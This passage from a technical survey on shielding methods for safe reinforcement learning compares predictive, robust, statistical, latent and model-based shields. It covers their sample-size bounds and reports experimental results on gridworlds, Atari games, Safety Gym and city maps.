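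The shield was tested on two grids of at most 7 by 7 squares. In the first, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In the second, a gate that had been open in training stayed closed until the third step. The table shows the number of steps the agents took as a multiple of the fewest possible, and the computing time per step, averaged over several starting squares.

| Agent | Blocked route: steps | Blocked route: seconds per step | Closed gate: steps | Closed gate: seconds per step |
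|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shield that stops the agent | Never arrived | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, *N* = 0 | Never arrived | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, *N* = 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, *N* = 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |
| Retrained without a shield | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |

An agent with neither a shield nor retraining collided in both grids. On the blocked route, looking one step further let an agent that had otherwise gone in circles reach the goal by a nearly optimal path. The remaining delay came partly from occasional random actions.

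The simplest shield did best at the gate because waiting happened to be the right choice. Jin and colleagues point out that a detour would have been better if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later. The retrained agent always took the detour, while the predictive shield let the agent start the detour and turn back when the gate opened.

The retrained agent only had to look up its next action in a table, yet took 0.7 seconds per step, so the absolute times probably reflect the software more than the method. On the blocked route, the predictive shield added about 0.4 seconds per step with *N* = 1 and 1.0 seconds with *N* = 2, even though the grid had at most 49 squares.

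## What guarantee remains when the dynamics are noisy or estimated from data?

Bastani's proof assumes that the system arrives in exactly the state the shield simulated, but a real car never quite does. Suppose the car facing the wall at position 20 is at position 9.5 with speed 4, and the learned policy proposes holding that speed. The model predicts position 13.5, from which full braking would stop the car at 19.5, so the shield accepts the action. But the road is wet, and the car slides to 14.1. Full braking would now stop it at 20.1, so it hits the wall.

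The induction needs the car to be in a recoverable state after every step, and the shield has checked only the state it predicted. The car may also slide during each braking step, so even a correct first prediction doesn't ensure a safe stop. Designers have three ways to repair the argument:

| Repair | What the designer needs | What the shield can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error margins | A limit that no error ever exceeds | Safety forever, as long as the limit holds |
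| Sampled rollouts | A simulator with realistic random errors | The backup policy will probably work, apart from a small chance that the sample was misleading |
| Calibrated uncertainty regions | A model whose stated uncertainty matches its real errors | The backup policy will probably work, as long as the calibration is right |

### Margins for the worst case

Suppose the car never moves more than 0.2 further than predicted in one step. If it holds its speed at 4 and then brakes, it makes four moves before it stops, so it may end up 0.8 beyond the predicted stopping point. The shield therefore accepts the action only if the predicted stopping point is below 19.2. The induction then works again, because the first move uses at most 0.2 of the margin and leaves at least 0.6 for the three braking moves, so the car can still stop safely from its actual position. The terminal safe set also needs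 a margin so that errors cannot push the system out of it.

In an unstable system, errors grow as well as add up. Suppose the robot whose lean doubles at each step is also pushed an unexpected 0.01 degrees per step. If its backup plan is a fixed list of motor commands, the robot is 0.03 degrees off the plan after two steps and about 10 degrees off after ten, by which time it has fallen. If the motor instead corrects the measured deviation at every step, and is strong enough to do so, the deviation never exceeds 0.01 degrees. A margin is therefore practical in such a system only if the backup policy reacts to errors.

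### Sampling the recovery

Many disturbances have no hard limit, and a margin for the strongest conceivable gust might forbid the car to move at all. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, settle for a high probability of recovery. They assume that the designer knows how the system moves without noise, and how likely each random disturbance is. Their shield checks a proposed action as follows:

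1. Predict the next state, and plan a path from there to a rest state, ignoring disturbances.
2. Simulate the recovery *N* times with random disturbances. In each simulation, a tracking controller plans again at every step to stay close to the path.
3. For each time step, fit a box around the simulated deviations from the path. Together the boxes form a tube.
4. Accept the action if the whole tube is safe and its end lies in the terminal safe set.

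For a system with *n* state variables, they require

*N* ≥ (*n* · ln(2*eN*/*n*) + ln(4/*δ*)) / *ε*².

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, a box then covers at least a share 1 − *ε* of the states that could occur at that time step. For a cart and pole, with *n* = 4 and both *ε* and *δ* at 1%, this takes about 605,000 simulations. (The proof takes the standard measure of complexity for boxes to be *n*, but it is 2*n*, and correcting this nearly doubles the number.)

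The formula gives a much larger sample size than necessary because it holds for any box that contains the sample. The smallest such box can miss more than *ε* of the probability only if the whole sample missed an outer strip of probability *ε*/(2*n*) at one of the box's 2*n* faces. A textbook argument then shows that (2*n*/*ε*) · ln(2*n*/*δ*) simulations are enough, which is about 5,300 here.

The errors also add up over the recovery. A recovery of *T* steps has a tube of *T* + 1 boxes, so the permitted risk is (*T* + 1)*ε*. The main theorem covers a single step of the real system. If the current state is recoverable in this probabilistic sense, so is the next one, apart from a chance of at most 2(*T* + 1)*δ* that the samples were misleading. Li and Bastani acknowledge that this doesn't make an endless run safe, and point out that no method could under their assumptions, since every step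 brings some chance of a disturbance too large to correct.

The probability is also an average over the next disturbance so, as with the robots in the corridors, an action can pass a 1% limit even though one gust in 100 makes a crash unavoidable.

### Perfect safety, with shortcuts

Li and Bastani tested the robust shield on a cart and pole and on two particles moving among random obstacles, one that could accelerate in any direction and one that steered like a car. Random noise of up to 0.01 disturbed the velocities at each step. The robust shield had no violations in 50 scenarios, each run with three random seeds. The ordinary model predictive shield, which ignores the noise, was only slightly safer than the learned policy alone, which was often unsafe. The broken induction therefore matters in practice even when disturbances are small.

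The robust shield reduced performance somewhat. For the particle that steers like a car, it lowered the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%. A version with a linear backup controller was equally safe but intervened more often, because it could recover the pole from fewer combinations of angle and speed.

However, the tested shield didn't have the guarantee. To save time, Li and Bastani computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them everywhere. They also estimated the terminal safe set from long simulations without proving that the system stays in it. They say that the theoretical guarantee doesn't hold with these shortcuts, and that the method is still too slow for production systems. The results support combining a tracking controller with a margin, but they don't test the probability bound. Even 150 runs without a violation are compatible with a failure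 rate of up to 2% (at the 95% confidence level).

### Counting successes instead of drawing boxes

A shield doesn't need to know where the simulated recoveries go if it knows how many succeed. Bastani, Li and Xu proposed statistical model predictive shielding in 2021, which also samples from a known random model. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, each check needs

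*K* ≥ ln(1/*δ*) / ln(1/(1 − *ε*)) + 1

simulations to establish, with confidence 1 − *δ*, that the risk is at most *ε*. One can derive nearly the same number from a test that accepts an action only if every simulation succeeds. If the true risk were above *ε*, the probability of *K* successes in a row would be below (1 − *ε*)^*K*, which the formula keeps below *δ*.

For a permitted risk of 1% and a confidence of 99%, 460 simulations per check are enough, far fewer than the boxes need. But the number grows in inverse proportion to the permitted risk, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Shields need limits this strict because the risks of separate steps add up over an episode.

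### Calculating the uncertainty

In the Gaussian process paper, the agent learns the dynamics from its own experience, and the check avoids sampling. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation, which is small where the model has plenty of similar data and large elsewhere.

The shield starts with the measured state and its sensor noise. It predicts the effect of the learned policy's action, then of up to *N* steps of the backup policy, carrying the uncertainty forward to get an ellipsoid of likely states at every step. The shield accepts the action if all the ellipsoids are safe and the last one lies inside the terminal safe set. Because the backup policy is linear, the ellipsoids can be calculated with formulas instead of sampling, and a stricter risk limit makes them larger without adding computation.

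Like *RECREG* by Goodall and Belardinelli, the shield limits the risk at each step, here the risk of failing on the way back to the terminal safe set, and these limits add up to a limit for the episode. If the shield refuses an action, the backup policy continues along a recovery whose risk the shield has already counted. In the cart-pole task, 200 steps at 1 in 10,000 each add up to 2%. (The paper states a step risk of 1 in 100,000, but this total and its figure of 46,000 simulations both fit 1 in 10,000.)

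The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The designer supplies a backup policy and a terminal safe set that the policy never leaves, whatever the disturbances. The agent starts in this set.
- A small change in the state or action has at most a proportionally small effect on the next state.
- With high probability, the model's errors stay within a known multiple of its stated uncertainty.
- The predictions are close enough to a Gaussian distribution that skew and heavy tails don't matter.

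The first assumption requires knowledge that the agent is supposed to lack. In the cart-pole and mountain car experiments, the designer derived the backup policies and terminal sets from the true equations of motion, which were unknown to the agent.

The paper tests the Gaussian assumption on 5,000 simulated states per time step. The cart-pole predictions mostly passed, but in the obstacle tasks more than half of the time steps failed. With samples this large, a time step can fail because of harmless deviations. But the shield depends on the outermost 1 in 10,000 of the distribution, and a sample of 5,000 would contain an average of only 0.5 states from that region.

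The ellipsoids are also too small to contain 99.99% of a four-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The paper takes their radius, 3.82 standard deviations, from the one-dimensional case, and in four dimensions that radius covers only about 99.4%. The check is still strict enough for a single linear limit, such as the maximum pole angle, at a single time step. But a recovery has to respect several limits over many steps, so its total risk can exceed the promised 1 in 10,000.

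### Safety, reward and computing time

The shielded agent had some violations earlier in training, while the model was still poorly calibrated, but none in any of the ten tasks at the end. The table shows average returns over five runs for four of the tasks. MPS and DMPS are the ordinary and dynamic versions of model predictive shielding, and both had an exact model and a noise-free environment. CPO is constrained policy optimisation, which limits the average cost without a shield. The brackets give CPO's probability of staying safe.

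| Task | Gaussian process shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with a target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98.0%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) |
| Two obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92.4%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (97.6%) |

Learning the dynamics instead of knowing them reduced reward surprisingly little, except in the cart-pole task. The lead over DMPS in the obstacle task is within the margin of error.

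Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables that earns one point for every step it stays upright. Its score of 1,000 is less impressive than it looks, because its terminal safe set was so small that the shield overruled the learned policy at every step. The backup policy kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps. The terminal set was supported only by 256 random simulations per candidate, not by a proof.

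With 1,000 data points, using the formulas to choose one cart-pole action took 0.7 seconds for a recovery horizon of 5 and 6.5 seconds for a horizon of 100. Sampling 5,000 recoveries from the same model took 7 and 116 seconds for the same horizons. The formulas were faster partly because sampling from a Gaussian process is slow, and sampling from a simple simulator might be much faster. A real pole would fall long before either check finished. When the shield runs at every training step, the check takes up most of the training time.

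### Training the backup policy too

If nobody can design a backup policy, the agent may be able to learn one. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli train a backup policy alongside the learned policy. The method handles regular safety properties, which are rules about sequences of states whose violations a finite automaton can recognise. The automaton's state becomes part of the agent's state.

The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule, using an undiscounted penalty like the one Fatemi and colleagues use to find dead ends. The learned policy assigns a value of zero to every action the shield refuses. Since rewards in this setting are never negative, a refused action can't have a higher value than a permitted one, and the agent has no reason to keep proposing it.

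The method has three modes, depending on what the designer knows. In exact mode, the shield is given all the transition probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the start of training. In model-based mode, it estimates the probabilities by counting transitions. In model-free mode, it learns the risk of each action directly. All the proofs assume that any excessive risk becomes visible within a finite horizon.

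Goodall and Belardinelli prove that errors in estimated probabilities add up at most linearly with the horizon. To keep the total error below *ε*′ over *H* steps, the error at each step must therefore be at most *ε*′/*H*. The agent then has to try every action in every state a number of times that grows with

(*H*/*ε*′)² · (number of states),

apart from a logarithmic factor. With *H* = 30 and *ε*′ = 1%, the first factor is already 9 million.

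Their convergence theorem states that, in all three modes, the learned values approach the best values possible under the step-by-step risk limits, and the final shielded policy meets the limit for the episode. The theorem requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, but a shield is meant to prevent some of those attempts. It gives no limit on violations before the values have converged.

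### What the learned versions achieved

In small environments with tables of values, the method met its safety target in most cases. A small version of Pac-Man, with a target of 99%, shows the difference between knowing the probabilities and learning them:

| Mode | Probability of staying safe | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Model-based | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Model-free | 89.4% | 0.912 |

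The model-based agent came close to the target but achieved almost nothing, and the model-free agent earned a good return but missed the target by a wide margin.

The neural version replaces the tables with a learned world model, so the guarantee holds only if that model is accurate enough. Even with an accurate model, its settings would be too loose to give a useful bound. They allow a 1% risk at every step, and a Seaquest episode can last 27,000 steps, so adding up the risks could give an upper bound of 270 on a probability that can't exceed 1.

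The neural results are still evidence that the shield reduces violations. For the Seaquest rule that gives the submarine 30 steps to surface with a diver, the violation rate was 2.5 per 10,000 with the shield and 17.9 for the same learning algorithm without it, and the shielded agent's return was slightly higher. For the other Seaquest rule, the rate fell only from 5.3 to 4.4. In three navigation tasks, the shield cut the violation rate by a factor of 9 to 23, but the agents lost about a fifth to three fifths of their return. Training took roughly twice as long with the shield.

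### When nobody can describe the unsafe states

All of these methods need a way to recognise an unsafe state. A designer may be able to simulate a rover rolling over on rough ground but not write down which combinations of slope, speed and steering cause it. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) instead tests whether the agent can return to a state already known to be safe. It assumes that the simulator is deterministic and that the agent can never leave an unsafe state, such as a rover lying on its roof. Any state from which the agent can return is therefore safe.

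The shield simulates the proposed action, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads back to the previous state. The search tries many random sequences and improves the promising ones. If it finds a way back, the shield accepts the action. Otherwise the agent proposes another, and after a set number of failures the shield ends the training episode.

This check would also keep the robot off the conveyor belt, however long the belt is, because the robot could never get back to the floor. If a way back exists but the search is too short to find it, the shield only becomes more cautious.

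Pflueger and Everett compared their shield's check with the true safety rule in 300,000 random runs of ten steps, in a space with 15 obstacles. The check counted the agent as having returned if it came within a distance *δ* of the previous state. It disagreed with the true rule 264,064 times with *δ* = 0.075, but only 27,974 times with *δ* = 0.15. In every disagreement the check rejected a safe action, so it never accepted an unsafe one. In training experiments, they report that the shield performed better than earlier methods based on reversibility and nearly as well as a shield that knew the true rule.

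But the tolerance *δ* removes the strict guarantee, because an unsafe state can lie within *δ* of a safe one. Pflueger and Everett acknowledge that a looser tolerance makes the shield more likely to accept an unsafe action. Their formal version even allows a way back with zero steps, so any action that changes the state by less than *δ* passes automatically. A simulator that models the ground incorrectly could also predict a way back that doesn't exist.

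The check also can't detect harm that the agent can drive away from, such as a scratch on another car. And it rejects safe actions that are irreversible. For example, every move drains the robot's battery, so if the state includes battery charge and the tolerance is strict, the robot could never leave its charger.

Outside training, the agent can't simply reset after a refusal. Pflueger and Everett suggest that it could retrace its steps using the stored plans, starting with the latest. But each plan brings it only to within *δ* of where the next one begins, so the errors can build up as it returns.

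## Can a learned world model or risk estimate warn of danger beyond the horizon?

The Seaquest submarine has no obvious terminal safe set, because it runs out of oxygen if it stays underwater and may surface only with a diver aboard. An agent that learns from the screen alone also has no emulator to run forward. It can instead learn a world model, which is a neural network trained to predict the environment's future. A safety critic, a learned estimate of the future risk or cost of being in a state, can take the place of the terminal safe set. Both the model and the critic can be wrong, especially while the agent has little experience.

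### Rollouts in a world model

He and colleagues introduced this kind of shield in 2021 and called it latent shielding. Their agent uses Dreamer, a learning algorithm that compresses observations into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and learns to predict how actions change it. They added a network that classifies each latent state as safe or unsafe. They trained it on labels from the real environment, so users still have to define what counts as a violation but don't have to describe how the environment works.

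Before each move, the shield does the following:

1. Apply the proposed action in the world model, then let the learned policy choose further actions, with some random noise, until the rollout is *H* steps long.
2. Repeat this *N* times.
3. Calculate the share of rollouts that contain a state labelled unsafe.
4. If the share is above a threshold, try other actions until one passes. If none does, act at random.

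The emulator-based Atari shield may have to try every action sequence. This shield samples only sequences the policy is likely to choose, so doubling the horizon only doubles the computation.

In He and colleagues' experiments, latent shielding had a horizon of two steps in a gridworld and six in a driving task. Goodall and Belardinelli give its horizon as 15 steps, but that was the length of the imagined sequences used to train the policy. A 15-step latent shield is possible, but He and colleagues didn't test one.

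In the gridworld, the agent saw an image of the grid and had to avoid forbidden squares. In the driving task, a car had to get close to a cliff edge without going over, and its controls sometimes stuck. The table gives averages over five trained agents. The exact shield used the real simulator.

| Task | Training violations: no shield | Latent shield | Exact shield | Violations per test episode: no shield | Latent shield | Exact shield |
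|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Randomly generated grids | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The latent shield made agents much safer after training in the grids, but on randomly generated grids it prevented only 8% of the violations during training. An agent on a safe square could always stay there, so one step of exact lookahead would have prevented all of them. The remaining violations must come from errors in the learned parts, the risk the threshold allows, and the time the shield was off.

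### Learning about danger by meeting it

He and colleagues left the shield off at first because an untrained network's labels are arbitrary. If the network labels every state as unsafe, the shield stops the agent from exploring and collecting the data that would correct the labels. If it labels every state as safe, the shield does nothing.

In the gridworld, the shield was off for the first ten episodes, then on in every third episode, then in every other one, and always on after 30 episodes. Over the first 100 episodes on the fixed grid, agents with this schedule consistently earned more reward than agents whose shield was on from the start. But the agent has no protection while the shield is off. He and colleagues accept that the agent has to visit unsafe states to learn what they are, unless it can train somewhere else first.

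A shield that works well can also deprive the world model of data about unsafe states. The agent with the exact shield had a worse world model than the agent with the latent shield. He and colleagues suggest this was because the agent with the exact shield never entered an unsafe state. If so, its world model would be least accurate for unsafe states, which a latent shield would need it to predict.

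A learned world model has one practical advantage over a risk score alone. When the shield overrules an action, an engineer can decode the imagined rollouts into images and see the accident the model predicted.

### Adding a safety critic

Because errors build up in long rollouts, Goodall and Belardinelli keep the rollouts short and add a safety critic's estimate at the end. They call the method approximate model-based shielding (AMBS). Their 2023 version uses DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, and trains these parts together:

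- a cost predictor, which should output a fixed cost *C* for a state that breaks the safety rule and 0 for any other state
- the learned policy, which maximises reward
- a backup policy, which minimises future cost and ignores reward
- two safety critics, which estimate the discounted future cost of following the learned policy.

At each step, the shield makes its decision as follows:

1. Starting from the current latent state, apply the proposed action and then follow the learned policy for *H* steps in the world model.
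2. Add up the predicted costs, discounted by a factor *γ* per step, and add the lower of the two critics' estimates for the final state.
3. Count the rollout as safe if the total is below *γ*^(*T*−1) · *C*, the cost of a single violation at step *T*, where *T* is longer than *H*.
4. Repeat for *m* rollouts and calculate the share that are safe.
5. Play the proposed action if the share is at least 1 − *Δ* + *ε*, and otherwise the backup policy's action. *Δ* is the permitted risk and *ε* is a margin for errors in the estimate.

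In the Atari experiments, *H* was 15, *T* was 30 and *m* was 512. With a permitted risk of 10% and a margin of 9 percentage points, at least 99% of the rollouts had to be safe, so the backup policy took over if six or more of the 512 were unsafe.

Goodall and Belardinelli use the conveyor belt to explain the critic's purpose. Once the critic has learned that the last cell leads to the acid, it can learn the same about the cell before, and so on back to the start of the belt. Two steps of lookahead are then enough to keep the robot off the belt. But the agent first has to learn about the acid, normally by falling into it.

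### How many rollouts are enough?

Let *p* be the probability that a rollout is unsafe, and let *p̂* be the share of unsafe rollouts among *m* independent ones. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by *ε* or more:

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 · e^(−2*mε*²).

To keep this probability at or below *δ*, set the right-hand side to at most *δ* and solve for *m*:

*m* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

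For an error of 0.1 at 99% confidence, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.01. The logarithm of 200 is about 5.30, and dividing it by 0.02 gives 264.9, so the shield needs 265 rollouts. The formula is the same as in Goodall and Belardinelli's first theorem, and it includes neither the horizon nor the number of states. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the number of rollouts to only 381, but halving the error quadruples it.

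The first theorem assumes the rollouts come from the true environment. The second theorem covers rollouts in a learned model and allows half of the permitted error to come from the model. The sampling error must then stay below 0.05, which requires 1,060 rollouts.

The Atari shield used 512 rollouts and a margin of 0.09, which allowed for a sampling error of up to 0.045. The shield only has to avoid underestimating the risk, so the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality applies, without the leading factor of 2. The probability of an underestimate of 0.045 or more is then at most about 13%, close to the 10% that Goodall and Belardinelli give.

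### What more rollouts can't fix

Hoeffding's inequality controls only the sampling error. If the world model leaves out a shark, a million rollouts will all leave it out.

The second theorem requires the model's probability for any next-step event to be within *ε*/*n* of the true probability, where *n* is the number of steps checked. With *ε* = 0.1 and *n* = 30, the limit is 1 in 300. The error over all 30 steps can be nearly twice the bound of *ε*/2, or 5%, given in the proof. For example, if the real environment has a 1 in 300 chance of a violation at every step and the model has none, the true risk over 30 steps is 9.5% but the model's estimate is zero.

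The proof goes wrong because it compares the states the two systems visit on average, but a violation depends on the whole path. The limit should be *ε*/(2*n*), or 1 in 600 here. A later paper by Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, measures the model's error differently, and its condition is strict enough for the result to hold.

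Such accuracy takes a great deal of data. By the 2023 paper's formula, an agent that learns by counting transitions in a gridworld, with four actions and four possible next squares, would need to try each action in a state about 46 million times. The formula is cautious, but this is still far more than 265 rollouts. There is no such count for a neural world model. Its training reduces the average error on past experience, whereas the theorem requires a limit on the error in every state, or at least, as Goodall and Belardinelli suggest, in every state that matters for safety.

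Neither theorem covers the critic's error, and two details of the method make the critic less cautious than it could be. First, the shield uses the lower of the two critics' cost estimates. This is the optimistic choice for costs, although taking the lower of two reward estimates is cautious in ordinary reinforcement learning. Goodall and Belardinelli chose the lower estimate to keep the shield from becoming too conservative.

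The shield also classifies each rollout as either safe or unsafe. In the first version of the method, *γ* was 0.999, so the cost cut-off for *T* = 30 was 97% of *C*. If a rollout ends in a state with a 90% risk of an immediate violation, a perfect critic adds 0.9*C* to the cost, and the rollout still counts as safe. If all 512 rollouts end like this, the shield estimates the risk as zero. The critic therefore works for the conveyor belt, where the acid is certain, but can miss dangers that are likely but not certain. Averaging the costs instead of classifying each rollout would avoid this.

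### Five Atari games

In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five of the Atari games with safety labels. The table compares it with DreamerV3 alone and with a version that penalizes violations and adjusts the penalty during training. Each agent had one training run of 10 million steps per game.

| Game | Violations: DreamerV3 | With a penalty | With AMBS | Best score: DreamerV3 | With a penalty | With AMBS |
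|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 19,832 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,365 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 97,200 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 1,940 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by between 21% in the racing game Enduro and 97% in Kung-Fu Master. In Enduro, the shielded agent still crashed about once every 76 steps. Two older algorithms without a shield had fewer crashes there, 129,012 for IQN and 108,000 for Rainbow.

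The scores are weaker evidence because the best episode in a single run depends heavily on luck. In the first version of the method, which used DreamerV2 and a stricter surfacing rule, the shield cut Seaquest violations from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest the shield can raise scores in these games because avoiding violations also helps the agent earn points.

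### When the shield and the policy fight

Safety and reward conflict more in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the shortest way to a goal may cross a hazard. When Goodall and Belardinelli tried AMBS there in 2024, the returns varied widely. They suspect that the learned policy kept steering the robot through the hazard toward the goal, while the shield kept making it brake.

The learned policy was trained with a penalty for predicted costs, in three variants. Over five runs per task, the shielded agents had 41% to 63% fewer violations than an unshielded agent with an adaptive penalty. Their returns were also lower. In the hardest task, they averaged between 9.2 and 10.6, compared with 15.8 for the unshielded agent. The simplest variant became unstable when trained ten times as long.

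The conflict arises partly because the shield checks what would happen if the learned policy stayed in control. A car that is far from a wall fails the check if its policy would eventually hit the wall, even though the car has plenty of time to brake. A more serious problem is that the shield may intervene too late. When the check fails, the backup policy takes over, but the shield has never tested whether the backup policy can still prevent the accident. Goodall and Belardinelli note that safety then depends on the backup policy having finished learning.

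*RECREG*, the 2026 successor to AMBS by the same authors, instead tests the backup policy, as model predictive shielding does. In Seaquest, its average reward over five runs was higher than that of AMBS under both rules tested.

### Learning the safety of a whole manoeuvre

A shield can avoid rollouts if it learns the risk of longer manoeuvres directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does this for options, which are ready-made skills that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction.

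Their method starts from a one-step shield. A small program combines sensor readings with safety rules, such as "don't enter a square with a pedestrian", and outputs the probability *p*(*s*, *a*) that action *a* is safe in state *s*. The safety of an option *o* is the probability that every step of it is safe:

safety(*s*, *o*) = E[ *p*(*s*, *a*) · ( *β*(*s*′) + (1 − *β*(*s*′)) · safety(*s*′, *o*) ) ].

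Here *β*(*s*′) is the probability that the option ends when it reaches the next state *s*′, and E is the average over the option's actions and the states that can follow. If a street takes three steps and each step is 90% safe, the option's safety is 0.9³, or about 73%.

The agent can learn these values without a transition model. After each real step, the critic adjusts its estimate towards *p*(*s*, *a*) if the option has ended, and otherwise towards *p*(*s*, *a*) times its estimate for the new state. The values don't depend on how the agent chooses between options, so the critic can learn from any past experience with them. The AMBS critics, by contrast, are meant to learn values that change whenever the learned policy changes.

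The shield multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by the option's safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the policy is equally likely to take two streets, one 90% safe and the other 10% safe. With the shield, the agent takes the dangerous street 10% of the time, so its risk is 18%. Blocking the dangerous street entirely would lower the risk to 10%. If both streets are only 1% safe, the agent still takes each one half the time.

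Ascari and colleagues tested the method on two city maps, with ten runs of 500,000 steps each. During school hours, pedestrians blocked the shortest route. On the smaller map, the agent repeated its previous move 30% of the time, so it could skid into pedestrians. Some agents used a critic trained in advance, and others trained one as they went.

On the smaller map, agents with a pretrained critic had 98% fewer violations than agents with the one-step shield, and agents that trained the critic along the way had 75% fewer. Both versions learned a nearly optimal route. On the larger map, agents with a pretrained critic had close to zero violations, and those without pretraining had 87% fewer than an agent that used the same options with no shield. Agents with the one-step shield also had few violations there, but they never learned to reach the goal. Using the pretrained critic added almost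 nothing to the training time, while training it along the way added about a third to three quarters.

These improvements are large, but they were measured in small environments. The agent observes only its position and whether school is in session, so the critic has fewer than 15,000 values to learn even on the larger map. Ascari and colleagues also assume that the options are given, the rules are correct and the sensors have no noise.

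The critic also estimates safety only up to the end of the option. An option that carries the robot onto the first cell of the conveyor belt and ends there has a safety of 100%, but if it ends only when the robot leaves the belt, its safety is zero. The designer's choice of options therefore sets the horizon, and an agent can still enter a dead end between two options.

### Why a critic can't replace a terminal safe set

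With either a safety critic or a terminal safe set, a shield can evaluate one state instead of checking an endless future. The designer of a terminal safe set has proved that the backup policy can keep the system safe forever from any state in the set. A safety critic gives a risk estimate fitted to past experience, without such a proof.

The induction behind model predictive shielding needs the proof, and a single wrong estimate can break it. If the critic wrongly rates the first cell of the belt as safe, the robot steps on and cannot get off, even if a later check detects the danger.

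Goodall and Belardinelli warn that if a shield wrongly allows a rewarding but unsafe action early in training, the learned policy may get stuck proposing it. Training for reward can therefore steer the agent towards the critic's errors, so the critic's average accuracy on past data may overstate how well it protects the agent.

However, a critic can give an estimate for any state, while a terminal safe set may be impossible to construct or, as for the simulated Hopper robot, too small to be useful. When no useful set is available, as in Seaquest, a critic that prevents half of the violations is still worth using.

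A shield learned from data can keep a safety guarantee if it accounts for the uncertainty in its estimates. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single estimate, and requires the agent to be safe even under the worst of them. If the set contains the true probabilities, which it does with high confidence, the agent meets its safety limit. In the experiments, agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew.

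A designer can also limit learned estimates to decisions where mistakes don't affect safety, as in the predictive shield that Jin and colleagues built for gridworlds. With that shield, a wrong estimate can send the agent on a detour but not into an obstacle.

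## How long should the horizon be?

The horizon has to be long enough for the shield to catch a mistake while the agent can still correct it, and short enough for the check to finish before the agent acts. The longest practical horizon depends mainly on whether the shield searches for a safe sequence of actions or simulates a backup policy chosen in advance.

### What each extra step costs

For an Atari agent with 18 actions, a full search covers 1,889,568 action sequences at five steps and about 3.6 trillion at ten. With a single backup policy, simulating ten steps takes only twice as long as simulating five.

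Suppose a shield has 50 milliseconds per decision and its simulator runs a million steps per second, which allows 50,000 simulated steps. If sequences with the same beginning share the work, a full search over four actions needs

4 + 4² + … + 4^*H* = (4^(*H*+1) − 4) / 3

simulated steps. That is 21,844 for seven steps of lookahead and 87,380 for eight, so the shield can look seven steps ahead. A simulator ten times as fast would add only two more steps. Other checks get much further with the same 50,000 steps:

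| What the shield simulates | Simulated steps | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All sequences of 18 actions | (18^(*H*+1) − 18) / 17 | 3 |
| All sequences of 4 actions | (4^(*H*+1) − 4) / 3 | 7 |
| 4 moves on an open grid, merging sequences that reach the same square at the same step | 4 · (1² + 2² + … + *H*²) | 32 |
| 460 random recoveries (for a risk of 1% at 99% confidence) | 460 · *H* | 108 |
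| One backup rollout | *H* | 50,000 |

Sampling can become slow if the designer limits the risk at each step of a recovery, as Li and Bastani do. The running time of their check is proportional to the length of the recovery and to 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the risk permitted per step. If the recovery becomes twice as long and its total risk must stay the same, *ε* must be halved. The shield then needs four times as many simulations, each twice as long, so the check takes about eight times as long.

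Optimising a plan also takes longer as the horizon grows, but in practice the time does not grow exponentially. For a robot arm, *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) reports that a full optimisation took 5.7 milliseconds over 5 steps and 39 milliseconds over 60. When a learned policy proposed the plan and a safety filter only had to check it, the times fell to 0.25 and 0.69 milliseconds.

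Some shields save time by searching for alternatives only when the planned action looks unsafe. *Shield-Loco* (2026), a filter for walking robots, first simulates the planned footholds and looks for others only if it predicts a violation. The Atari shield works in a similar way. This lowers the average checking time but not the maximum, and the slow checks happen when the agent is about to make a mistake.

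A designer can also use the available computing time to simulate more manoeuvres instead of a longer horizon. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulates several fallback policies in parallel, such as different ways to dodge an obstacle. Its filter uses the policy that leaves the widest choice of actions among those that stay safe. Ten manoeuvres of 100 steps each would need only 1,000 simulated steps. The method took milliseconds on average in simulations of driving and flight. However, it guarantees lasting safety only if the policies also have suitable terminal safe sets.

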